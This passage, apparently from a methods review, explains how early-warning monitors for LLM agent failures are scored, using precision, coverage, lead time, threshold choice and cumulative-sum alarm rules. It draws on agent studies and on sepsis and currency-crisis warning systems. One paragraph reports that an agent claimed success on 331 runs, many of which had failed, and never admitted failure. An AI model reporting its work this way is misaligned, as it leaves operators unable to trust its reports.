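| False-alarm budget | Apertus: precision | Early first alarms | Median first alarm | Llama: precision | Early first alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 75% | 253 tokens before | 47% | 72% | 368 tokens before |
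| 5% | 37% | 66% | 172 tokens before | 61% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| 1% | 70% | 43% | 38 tokens after | 87% | 18% | 250 tokens after |

On these two models, the probe's score tends to rise as a loop approaches and stay high during it, so the score often crosses a stricter threshold only after the loop has started. This is a serious problem for rare, reliable alarms, because the setting that makes Llama's alarm right 87% of the time also makes it late in more than four out of five cases.

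### Lead time among detected failures

Lead time can be measured only for failing runs that raise an alarm, so an average lead time leaves out every failure the monitor missed. Suppose monitor A flags 12 failing runs, each 4 turns before the failure begins. Monitor B flags the same 12 runs just as early, plus another 60 failing runs 1 turn before the failure begins. B's average lead time is only 1.5 turns, compared with 4 for A, even though B warns of 60 more failures.

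Rates calculated only over detected failures have the same weakness. With the 1% budget on Llama, random alarms come before the onset in 32% of the loops they flag, compared with 18% for the frozen probe. But random alarms flag only 7% of the loops, while the probe flags 97%, so random alarms give advance warning of about 2% of all loops and the probe of about 18%. De Negri and colleagues therefore read the early-warning rate together with the detection rate, and exclude from their timing comparisons any monitor that flags fewer than 90% of failures.

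Averaging lead time over only the early alarms makes a monitor look even better, because the result can never be negative. A monitor that is late nine times out of ten can have a long average lead time by this measure if the tenth alarm comes very early.

### Where the failure begins

Suppose a model starts writing a 200-token passage at token 1,000 and begins to repeat it at token 1,200. An alarm at token 1,100 is 100 tokens late if the loop is counted from the start of the first copy, and 100 tokens early if it is counted from the start of the second. De Negri and colleagues count from the first copy, which is the stricter choice.

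In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report much longer lead times for loops in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Their monitor scores each sentence from the model's activations, keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total gets high enough. On average, the alarm came more than 40 sentences, or about 1,500 tokens, before the repetition started. They count the onset from the point where the text repeats, but argue that the model's reasoning starts to go in circles well before that. If the onset were counted from that earlier point, some of the alarms might come after the loop had begun.

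The false-alarm rates differ too. According to De Negri and colleagues, the monitor in *Circular Reasoning* caught 64% to 76% of loops early but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy responses. Long lead times are easier to get when so many false alarms are allowed. The two studies also used different kinds of models and different mixtures of healthy and looping responses, so comparing 1,500 tokens with 172 tokens doesn't show which monitor is better.

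Even with an agreed definition, marking the onset too late can make a monitor look better than it is. For Apertus, the language-model judge placed 10 of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewer did. Any alarm between the two positions counted as a warning until the reviewer moved the onset earlier.

Scoring rules for monitors of harmful text can differ widely. In the comparison by De Negri and colleagues, one study counts an alarm as timely if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so an alarm before the sentence gets the same credit as one halfway through it. Another credits only alarms inside that sentence. A study of made-up facts counts any alarm before the onset as a miss. The same early alarm could therefore be a success in the first study and a mistake in the other two.

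### Stopping a run at the decisive error

In a multi-agent system, several language models share a task. For example, one might plan while another searches the web. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to follow such a system and decide after every turn whether to let it continue or raise an alarm. When the monitor raises an alarm, it also identifies the turn that went wrong, the agent responsible and the reason.

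Their onset is the "decisive error", the earliest turn where a correction could have led to success. Taken literally, this definition could pick out a harmless first turn, because a second attempt from there might have succeeded. The labelling was more practical. For most failing runs in mathematics and all failing runs in coding, the researchers took a successful run and inserted a mistake at a known turn. For most failures in the other tasks, which included web research, language models proposed the decisive error and other calls to a language model voted on it.

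These labels are sometimes debatable. In one run, the system had to say whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The managing agent wrongly answered "Yes" at turn 1 without looking anything up, then repeated the answer at turn 2. The official label puts the decisive error at turn 2. The monitor put it at turn 1, which seems at least as reasonable but counts as an error of one turn.

The test used 332 runs, of which 163 failed. The precision figures below are calculated from the published counts and rates. The timing rows cover failing runs that raised an alarm.

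| | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs | 129 | 215 | 289 |
| Precision | 97% | 66% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 43% | 86% |
| Alarm before the decisive error | 2% | 30% | 51% |
| Alarm at the decisive error | 40% | 48% | 39% |
| Alarm one turn later | 35% | 15% | 8% |
| Alarm more than one turn later | 22% | 6% | 2% |

AgentForesight's alarms are almost always right, but the alarm came before the decisive error in only 3 of the 125 failing runs it flagged. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues wanted, since they trained the monitor to stop a run at the error, before other agents build on it. In PREWARN's terms, AgentForesight is a detector. Its alarms can still come before the end of the run, which is what the paper means by early failure prediction.

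GPT-4.1 seems much quicker, with half of its alarms on failing runs coming before the error, but a monitor that flagged every run on its first turn would seem even quicker. GPT-4.1 also flagged 86% of the successful runs, and its 50% precision is almost the same as the 49% base failure rate.

The paper's main measure of timing is the average distance between the turn the monitor identifies as the decisive error and the turn where that error occurred. AgentForesight is off by 0.59 turns and the best competitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 1.77. This measures how well the monitor locates the error after raising an alarm, so the distance is zero even if the alarm comes five turns late, as long as the monitor identifies the right turn.

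The average also covers only detected failures, so a monitor that raises very few alarms can still do well on it. In one of the paper's comparisons, a version of the monitor with half of the training raised very few alarms but had a far better average distance on mathematics than the full version, 0.03 turns against 0.96. The full version did better, by 77 to 64, on a combined score that also penalises missed failures.

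Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts an alarm only if the monitor identifies the turn where the error occurred and raises the alarm promptly. If the alarm must come on that same turn, 36% of AgentForesight's alarms qualify, and they cover 29% of failing runs. With one extra turn allowed, the figures are 63% and 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers more of the failures when no delay is allowed (41%) but raises many more false alarms.

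A late alarm is still useful if someone can undo the damage. When the researchers rewound the failed runs to the turn AgentForesight identified as the source of the failure and let the system continue with that diagnosis, 107 of the 163 succeeded. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt without the diagnosis, but the experiment did not test this. An agent also cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

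### Sepsis alerts and the start of treatment

Hospitals have had the timing problem with alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early with antibiotics and fluids. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, calculates a risk score from a patient's records every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more out of 100 triggers an alert.

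Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis (HealthDay, 2021). Only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about when sepsis began. In the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise.

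A sepsis prediction can come before the official onset and still give doctors no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They scored the same model on 77,582 hospital stays with three cut-off points.

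| Scores included | AUROC | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so an alert before treatment, with a precision of 5%, carried essentially no information. The model's inputs include antibiotic orders, which suggests that much of its apparent performance reflected what doctors were already doing. This also helps explain Wong and colleagues' finding that scores often crossed the alert threshold only after a patient had received antibiotics or a lactate test.

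Some of the drop has more ordinary causes. A patient's record contains less information early in a stay, and a comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.51. Time at risk may also matter. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while a typical stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours and gave the model many more chances to produce a high score. Even so, the Epic model's AUROC fell more than the comparison model's (0.15 against 0.09), which suggests that it does depend on doctors' orders.

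The time when a patient meets the formal criteria may also be a poor reference point for judging whether an alert is useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. An alert 4 hours before the patient met that definition would be counted as early, even though it came 3 hours after the clinicians' average recommended treatment time.

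Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, with low precision and many alerts. AUROCs that high don't establish that the alerts came before sepsis, since the first version reached 0.87 when every score was counted.

### Reporting the timing of an alarm

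A report on an early alarm should state what event counts as the onset of the failure, who marked it, and how often a second person agreed. If people usually notice the problem on their own, as doctors do with sepsis, the report should also say when they noticed. For failures without a clear onset, such as a failed test suite, researchers can measure the time from the alarm to the end of the run, as long as they don't present it as warning time before the failure began.

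Any reported lead time should come with the false-positive rate at a threshold chosen before the test. Timing results should cover all failing runs, including those with no alarm. If a human needs two turns to step in, the useful number in the running example is how many of the 12 early alarms came at least two turns before the failure.

Random alarms with the same false-positive rate of 0.6% would flag about 2 of the 300 failing runs by turn 5, counting alarms both before and after the onset. The monitor's 12 advance warnings are therefore well above chance, even though they cover 4% of the failures and make up less than a third of its alarms.

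## How moving the threshold trades coverage for precision

An operator can lower a monitor's threshold to catch more failures, or raise it to reduce false alarms. The effect on precision depends on the base failure rate, coverage and the false-positive rate.

### The precision formula

Let π be the base failure rate, c the coverage and f the false-positive rate. A share πc of all runs fail and have an alarm, and a share (1 − π)f succeed and have an alarm. Precision is the first share divided by the total:

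precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

For the turn-5 alarm, πc = 0.30 × 0.12 = 0.036 and (1 − π)f = 0.70 × 0.0057 = 0.004, so precision is 0.036 / 0.040, or 90%.

Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds form:

odds of failure after an alarm = π / (1 − π) × c / f.

This is the calculation from the first section, where prior odds of 0.43 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 21 gave odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The odds form separates the effect of the tasks, which set the prior odds, from that of the monitor, which sets the likelihood ratio c / f. Moving the threshold changes only c / f.

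Any run that reaches a high threshold has also reached every lower one, so raising the threshold cannot increase c or f. Precision improves if f falls by a larger proportion than c. f usually does fall by more, because very high scores tend to be rarer among successful runs than among failing ones.

### Operating points of a coding monitor

Wang and colleagues published one of the fullest tables of this trade-off, for a monitor called FailFast. It is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that tracks much larger coding agents. The researchers trained it on 11 runs of the agent Qwen3.6-27B for each of 350 software issues, using both the final outcome and a measure of progress. To measure progress, they replayed each run's commands, tested the unfinished code along the way and recorded how many of the originally failing tests now passed.

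At each step, FailFast combines its outcome estimate, its progress estimate and the number of steps taken into one score. From step 20 of a possible 100, each score above the threshold counts as one of the votes for failure described in the first section. For each false-alarm budget, the researchers searched for the combination of threshold and vote count with the highest coverage.

The test used five runs on each of 100 new issues. Qwen3.6-27B failed in 167 of these 500 runs, a base rate of 33%. Wang and colleagues also tested a control that uses only the number of steps.

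| False-alarm budget | FailFast: coverage | Precision | Tokens saved by stopping | Step count: coverage | Precision | Tokens saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% | 19.8% | 67.3% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 69.7% | 28.0% | 29.9% | 60.2% | 22.1% |
| 15% | 58.1% | 66.4% | 37.5% | 40.7% | 60.2% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 56.6% | 29.6% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 33.7% |

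Moving from the tightest budget to the loosest more than doubles FailFast's coverage and lowers its precision by 17 points. Precision is an average over all the alarms, and the added ones are much worse than that average. If we convert the percentages back into runs, the step from 5% to 10% adds 42 alarms, of which 25 (60%) are correct. The two steps from 15% to 25% add 48 alarms, of which 17 (35%) are correct, which is barely better than picking runs at random. (Each budget has its own voting rule, so these are net changes and a few runs may have dropped out.) An operator deciding whether to loosen a threshold should look at the failure rate among the added alarms rather than the overall precision of 58.8%.

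Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 500 runs they used for grading, so the false-positive rates naturally came out close to the budgets. They report nearly identical results when they used one set of issues to choose the thresholds and another to grade them.

The step-count control does surprisingly well given that it ignores what the agent is doing. On a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, it matched FailFast at the 5% budget, with both reaching 34.7% coverage and 88.2% precision. But FailFast's alarms came earlier, so stopping the runs it flagged saved 15.7% of all tokens, compared with 10.9% for the step-count control.

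FailFast also worked without retraining on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model whose internal probabilities are not public, but it was weaker there. At the 5% budget, it had 22.7% coverage and 69.8% precision, compared with 17.8% and 64.4% for the step-count control. At the 25% budget, its coverage rose to 44.8% and its precision fell to 46.8%, compared with 32.5% and 40.8% for the control.

### When a stricter threshold does not raise precision

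Precision falls if the runs that a higher threshold removes fail more often than the runs that stay flagged.

Suppose the 4 successful runs flagged by turn 5 in the running example had some of the highest scores, perhaps because their tasks were unusually long and the agent solved them only eventually. Raising the threshold might then remove 20 flagged runs that all fail. The remaining 20 alarms would include 16 failures, so precision would drop from 90% to 80% and coverage from 12% to 5%.

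Precision may also be so high already that raising the threshold barely improves it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books*, simulated a market's order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, and tried to detect trouble before trading conditions deteriorated. As they raised the threshold, coverage fell from 0.74 to 0.31 while precision stayed above 0.95. The strictest setting therefore lost more than half of the detections and could have improved precision by less than 0.05.

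In this study, the detector raised an average of 8.3 alarms per simulation, of which 4.5 were correct. The paper describes the rest as false alarms that a "precision filter" suppressed. Counting all the alarms would give a precision of about 54%, so the filter may be why precision stayed so flat.

### The signals approach to currency crises

Economists faced the same choice in the 1990s, when Kaminsky and colleagues set a threshold for each indicator in their warning system for currency crises. The indicators with the best record included exports, output, share prices and the gap between the real exchange rate and its trend.

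The economists judged each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. This is f / c, the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that signals are as common in calm months as before a crisis. If the base rate is fixed, the threshold with the lowest ratio also has the highest precision.

In the running example, the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.05 at turn 5, 0.11 at turn 10 and 0.18 at turn 15. The turn-5 alarm has the lowest ratio, so it is the best of the three by this measure, although it ranked last on the Youden index. Both rankings are valid, but the Youden index favours an alarm that catches many failures because it subtracts the false-positive rate from coverage. The noise-to-signal ratio divides the false-positive rate by coverage, so a very rare alarm can do well.

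The ratio sets no minimum for coverage. A threshold that flagged one failing run out of 300 and no successful ones would have a perfect ratio of zero. Minimising the ratio therefore doesn't guarantee a balance between false signals and missed crises, although Kaminsky and colleagues describe their thresholds as such a balance in the working-paper version. Anyone using the ratio for an agent monitor should first decide the lowest coverage they will accept.

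Edison found that the approach anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* lists a high false-alarm rate and an inability to predict exact timing among the shortcomings of such early-warning systems.

### Precision where failures are rare

Suppose someone uses an alarm with FailFast's 30.5% coverage and a 5% false-positive rate on tasks where only 3% of runs fail. Of 1,000 runs, 30 fail, and the alarm catches about 9 of them. It also flags about 49 of the 970 successful runs. Precision is therefore about 16%, compared with 76% on the original tasks.

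Better coverage could raise precision to 38% at most, because an alarm that caught all 30 failures would still have 49 false alarms. De Negri and colleagues' probe on Apertus caught every loop at a similar base rate, and its precision was about 37%, close to this limit.

Reaching 90% precision at a base rate of 3% would take a likelihood ratio of 291. With 12% coverage, that means a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, or one false alarm in roughly 2,400 successful runs. A 5% false-positive budget is more than a hundred times too loose for failures this rare.

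Base rates also explain most of the difference in precision between the two Qwen agents at the 5% budget. FailFast's precision was 88% on Qwen3.5-9B and 76% on Qwen3.6-27B, with similar likelihood ratios of about 7.0 and 6.4. Qwen3.5-9B failed in 52% of its runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. With a 33% failure rate and the same likelihood ratio, precision on Qwen3.5-9B would have been about 78%. An alarm's precision can therefore fall when the agent improves, even if the monitor distinguishes failures from successes equally well.

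These calculations assume that coverage and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new setting, but they often change. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor that uses records such as tool calls, error messages and the text of each step to learn what healthy runs look like, and raises an alarm when a run differs from them. When Dubey set up the monitor on runs of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.527, about the same as guessing. Setting it up again on Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

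A smaller change can also upset a threshold. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that carries out tasks on a desktop computer. When they replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, the false-positive rate at the old threshold tripled. The scores still had some predictive value (AUROC 0.717), so the misplaced threshold accounted for much of the problem.

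A published precision figure applies only to the agent and mixture of tasks it was measured on. To estimate precision for a different agent or mixture, an operator needs new values for the base rate, false-positive rate and coverage. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate is the easiest of the three to measure because successful runs are plentiful, and coverage is the hardest because it requires many failures.

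### What summary scores leave out

A single yes-or-no alarm has an AUROC that depends only on coverage and the false-positive rate. Pick one failing run and one successful run at random. The alarm ranks them correctly if it flags the failing run and leaves the other alone, which has probability c(1 − f). If it flags both or neither, the two are tied and count as half. Adding these up gives

AUROC = c(1 − f) + ½ [cf + (1 − c)(1 − f)] = ½ + ½ (c − f).

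The turn-5 alarm has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.0057), or 0.557. A monitor that flagged the same 40 runs and ranked the other 960 at random would also get 0.557 on average. Most researchers would dismiss a monitor with that AUROC as close to useless.

A very different alarm, with 50% coverage and a false-positive rate of 38.6%, also has an AUROC of 0.557, because its coverage exceeds its false-positive rate by the same amount. At a base rate of 30%, its precision is only 36%.

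Good AUROCs can be just as uninformative about the highest scores. Dubey tested the same monitor, unchanged, on two collections of runs from other researchers and got similar AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.779. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in the first collection and 31.1% of the unsafe runs in the second. On the first collection, the monitor ranked runs reasonably well overall but was almost useless as a rare alarm.

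Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between two monitors of the same agent. One combined behavioural signs of trouble, such as phrases like "going in circles", unusual timing and unexpected changes on the screen. The other counted the tokens the agent had written. On finished runs, the behavioural monitor had an AUROC of 0.828 and the token-based one 0.802, a difference too small to rule out chance. As alarms during the run with a 20% budget, the behavioural monitor caught 56% of failures and the token-based one 38%, though the alarm used a slightly different set of signals from the score for finished runs. At a 5% budget, the token-based monitor caught more failures, 27% compared with 24%, but with only 71 failures in total that is a difference of about two runs.

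#### Precision-recall areas

Researchers who study rare events often prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of coverage and is more sensitive to the highest scores than AUROC is. The monitor that picks out the turn-5 alarm's 40 runs and ranks the rest at random would have an area of about 0.42, compared with 0.30 for random scores. That looks more promising than its AUROC of 0.557, but the alarm's 90% precision would still be hard to guess from it.

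In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report both this area and the results at a fixed threshold. After every step, their monitor estimates the chance that a run will end in failure within a given number of further steps. They trained it on four sets of recorded agent runs: web browsing (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), a range of practical tasks (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). The figures below are for failures within three steps and a nominal 10% budget. An alarm on the last step doesn't count. The likelihood ratios and precision are calculated from the published rates and numbers of runs.

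| | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall area | 0.836 | 0.699 | 0.591 | 0.556 |
| Area for random scores | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Coverage | 51% | 99.7% | 74% | 96% |
| False-positive rate | 7.4% | 12.3% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Base failure rate | 78% | 34% | 73% | 67% |
| Precision | 96% | 80% | 96% | 95% |

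WebArena has the largest area by a wide margin, but its alarm catches only about half of the failures and has the lowest likelihood ratio. TerminalBench has the smallest area and the highest likelihood ratio. Part of the reason is that the area is calculated over steps, while coverage is calculated over runs. WebArena runs are short, so 30% of the steps in its test set fall within three steps of a failure, and even random scores get an area of 0.30. Only 7% of TerminalBench steps are that close to a failure.

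The precision row is also hard to compare across benchmarks, because precision depends on how often runs fail. The τ²-Bench alarm has the lowest precision because most τ²-Bench runs succeed, even though its likelihood ratio is higher than WebArena's.

The area also depends on what the monitor is trained to predict. When Huang and colleagues trained the TerminalBench monitor to predict failure at any later point instead of within three steps, the area rose from 0.556 to 0.963. The area for random scores also rose, from 0.07 to 0.76, because most TerminalBench runs eventually fail. Coverage fell from 96% to 88%, and the false-positive rate rose slightly.

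The two kinds of result can differ widely for the same monitor. Huang and colleagues reported that an earlier version had an area of 0.900 on WebArena, its highest on the four benchmarks. At a 10% budget, that version flagged 29% of the failing runs and gave an early warning in fewer than 1%.

### Rules for raising the alarm

If an alarm goes off at the first crossing, one noisy score is enough for a false alarm. Requiring several crossings, in total or in a row, filters out isolated peaks. A cumulative sum goes further and adds up evidence from every turn:

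Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k),

where C starts at zero and k is a reference value for an ordinary score. Scores above k push the sum up, scores below k pull it down, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches its own threshold.

Two invented runs show the difference. Run X scores 0.82, 0.40, 0.83 and 0.85 over four turns, and run Y scores 0.70 on every turn. Every rule uses a threshold of 0.8, and k is 0.5.

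| Rule | Alarm in run X | Alarm in run Y |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | turn 1 | none |
| Two crossings in total | turn 3 | none |
| Two crossings in a row | turn 4 | none |
| Cumulative sum | turn 4 | turn 4 |

Only the cumulative sum flags run Y, whose scores are somewhat high on every turn but never cross 0.8. The drawback is that the sum needs several turns to build up.

Dubey's results show how much those turns matter. Dubey compared the monitor, which adds up how far each step differs from the expected one, with a simpler monitor that scores each step separately. In 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the cumulative monitor caught 9 percentage points more of the failures when the run ended within three steps of the onset, 14 points more when four to eight steps remained, and 40 points more when nine or more remained. This pattern is what one would expect from accumulation,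 but the two monitors also differ in other ways that may explain part of the gap.

An alarm's performance depends as much on the score it uses as on the rule for combining scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors by how many tokens a model writes between starting to make things up and the alarm, counting only the cases each detector caught. At the same false-alarm rate, a cumulative sum with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens, while a detector that scored each token separately took 31. A cumulative sum based on a simple bell-curve model of the data took 41, which was slower than using no cumulative sum. Kumar and colleagues found something similar at their 20% budget, where a cumulative sum of tokens caught 38% of failures and a plain limit on the number of steps caught 47%.

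Requiring several consecutive crossings doesn't make the alarm fire earlier either. De Negri and colleagues required 16 or 64 consecutive high-scoring tokens before an alarm, which filtered out isolated peaks on healthy responses and let them lower the threshold without exceeding the 5% budget. More of the tokens before a loop then counted as high-scoring, but the first alarm came no earlier because it couldn't fire until the sequence was complete.

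A stricter threshold can also seem to give more warning when it gives less. In Kumar and colleagues' main results, the behavioural alarm had these operating points, with precision calculated from the published rates:

| False-alarm budget | Coverage | Precision | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 42 |
| 10% | 42% | 61% | 31 |
| 20% | 61% | 48% | 19 |

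The alarm is a cumulative sum, which cannot reach a high threshold before a lower one. Tightening the threshold therefore makes the alarm fire later, or at best at the same step, in every run it still flags. The median warning is longest at the strictest setting because that setting catches mainly long failures, which have many steps left when the alarm fires.

### Runs without an alarm

The odds form also works for runs that the monitor leaves alone. Not raising an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by

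(1 − c) / (1 − f),

the share of failing runs without an alarm divided by the share of successful runs without one. For the turn-5 alarm this is 0.88 / 0.994, or 0.885. The odds go from 0.43 to 0.38, which gives the 27.5% failure rate among unflagged runs from the first section, barely below the 30% base rate.

Removing the false alarms would hardly change the failure rate among unflagged runs. If the monitor flagged the same 36 failures and no successful runs, its precision would be 100%, but 27.4% of the unflagged runs would still fail. The lack of an alarm is reassuring only if the monitor catches more of the failures. For FailFast on Qwen3.6-27B, 27% of unflagged runs fail at the 5% budget and 17% at the 25% budget, compared with 33% of all runs.

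The agent's own reports are no substitute for an alarm. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the agent could declare that it had failed, but it never did so in about 9,100 calls to the model. It claimed success at the end of 331 runs, of which 267 (80.7%) had succeeded. The success rate over all 361 runs was 80.3%, so a run that ended with a claim of success was barely more likely to have succeeded than any other run picked at random.

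When coverage is very high, the absence of an alarm can be good evidence that a run succeeded. On TerminalBench, Huang and colleagues' alarm caught 96% of failures, and only about 8% of the runs it never flagged failed, compared with 67% of all runs. The 8% figure applies only to completed runs. A run that hasn't been flagged by the halfway point may still be flagged later, so its chance of failure at that point is higher than 8%.

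## Why reliable early alarms miss most failures

The turn-5 alarm leaves 264 failing runs unflagged. Lowering its threshold helps only if those runs already score higher than successful ones at turn 5, and many may not. The evidence of failure may not exist yet, or the agent may still change course. The monitor may detect only one kind of failure. Training may also have removed the sign that the monitor relies on.

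### Evidence that comes late

Baidya and colleagues measured where the evidence of failure appears in their five collections of runs. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) read each failed run in full and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Turns with an average rating of 4 or more counted as highly relevant.

| | Highly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
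|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuasion chats | 9.0% | 59% |
| Software tools (AppWorld) | 11.3% | 63% |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 9.5% | 69% |

In a 20-turn run, that is one or two highly relevant turns, with the first between turn 12 and turn 17. Rarity alone doesn't explain why they come so late, because a single turn placed at random would fall halfway through on average, and the first of two would fall about a third of the way through. A monitor at turn 5 of a typical failing run therefore has only much weaker signs to use.

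One weakness of the ratings is that the judges knew how each run ended. The turn where a customer gives up is obviously relevant to an unresolved support chat, but the cause may be a wrong answer ten turns earlier that looked harmless. A turn can also help predict failure without seeming relevant to it, such as an opening request that is unusually hard to satisfy. Human annotators found the same pattern in 50 runs, and their ratings correlated with the models' average at 0.49 to 0.74, but that check does not remove the effect of hindsight. Baidya and colleagues use the ratings to describe failed runs, not to train their monitor.

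A better test is whether a monitor designed to find a few decisive turns makes better predictions. Baidya and colleagues combined two scores, both trained only on the final outcomes of runs. The prefix score learns from every partial run, each labelled with its eventual outcome. The evidence score starts from complete runs. It gives each turn k a risk sₖ and a weight πₖ, where the weights add up to 1, and predicts the outcome from

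r = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + π_T s_T,

where T is the last turn. To predict well, the network has to put most of the weight on the turns that matter. These weights depend on the whole run, so a second network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The monitor then keeps the largest contributions πₖsₖ it has seen.

The prefix score rises early, but the evidence score, which rises much later, is more accurate. Among runs with similar prefix scores, those with more evidence usually failed more often, so the evidence score adds information. With the best threshold for each, combining the two scores raised accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% in customer support and from 68.9% to 79.7% in appointment booking. In the other three collections, the gain was only 2 or 3 points.

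The two large gains came in the collections where highly relevant turns were rarest and latest. We would expect this if the late-evidence explanation is right, but five collections are too few to be sure. These accuracy figures also don't account for when the alarm came. Failures that the monitor catches through late evidence increase coverage by the end of the run but add little to coverage by turn 5.

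### Agents that change course

Early signs can also mislead because the agent later abandons what it was doing. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in research agents, which search the web and read pages to answer difficult questions. They tested five open models on BrowseComp (questions with hard-to-find answers), its Chinese counterpart, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, allowing up to 80 searches and page visits per run.

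At every step the model gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. At the final step, stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at the 90% point.

The same gap appears when low confidence serves as an alarm. Across the models and benchmarks, 62% of runs failed on average.

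| Alarm if confidence is below | Halfway: precision | Halfway: coverage | Final step: precision | Final step: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68% | 62% | 95% | 46% |
| 90 | 64% | 96% | 88% | 76% |

With the threshold at 80, an alarm halfway through a run multiplies the odds of failure by roughly 1.3, and an alarm at the final step by roughly 12. The later alarm is reliable, but it comes too late to save the run. It can still help in deciding whether to try again.

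Li, Yu and colleagues attribute much of this to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel laureate among their students, and then combined the two. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over these searches, then rose to 95 once it had found and checked the right person. An alarm at the low point would have flagged a successful run. An agent can also be confident halfway through and still fail.

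A search of the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. It found at least one in 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. These are probably underestimates, because the search found only 76% of the switches in hand-labelled runs.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For one model on BrowseComp, the AUROC of its confidence was between 0.49 and 0.57 one step before that switch, depending on question difficulty, and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. It rose for easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the improvement.

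However, confidence measured five steps after the last switch is also measured five steps closer to the end of the run, where it is more informative anyway. Comparing these runs with runs that never switched, at the same distance from the end, would separate the two effects. An operator also can't tell during a run whether a switch will be the last.

Coding tasks provide some further support. On TerminalBench, where agents work through a command line, three models had halfway AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Half of the runs contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. Commands can change files and settings, so an early mistake in coding is harder to recover from than an unproductive web search. This explanation fits both results, though coding also differs from web research in other ways.

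The wording of the confidence question may account for some of the weak early signal. In the main experiment, the researchers asked how likely the next action was to find useful information, not whether the run would succeed. They also tried two versions that asked whether the current path would lead to the right answer, and found the same overall pattern for one model on two benchmarks. But even with these wordings, an agent could correctly report low confidence in its current path and later succeed by another one.

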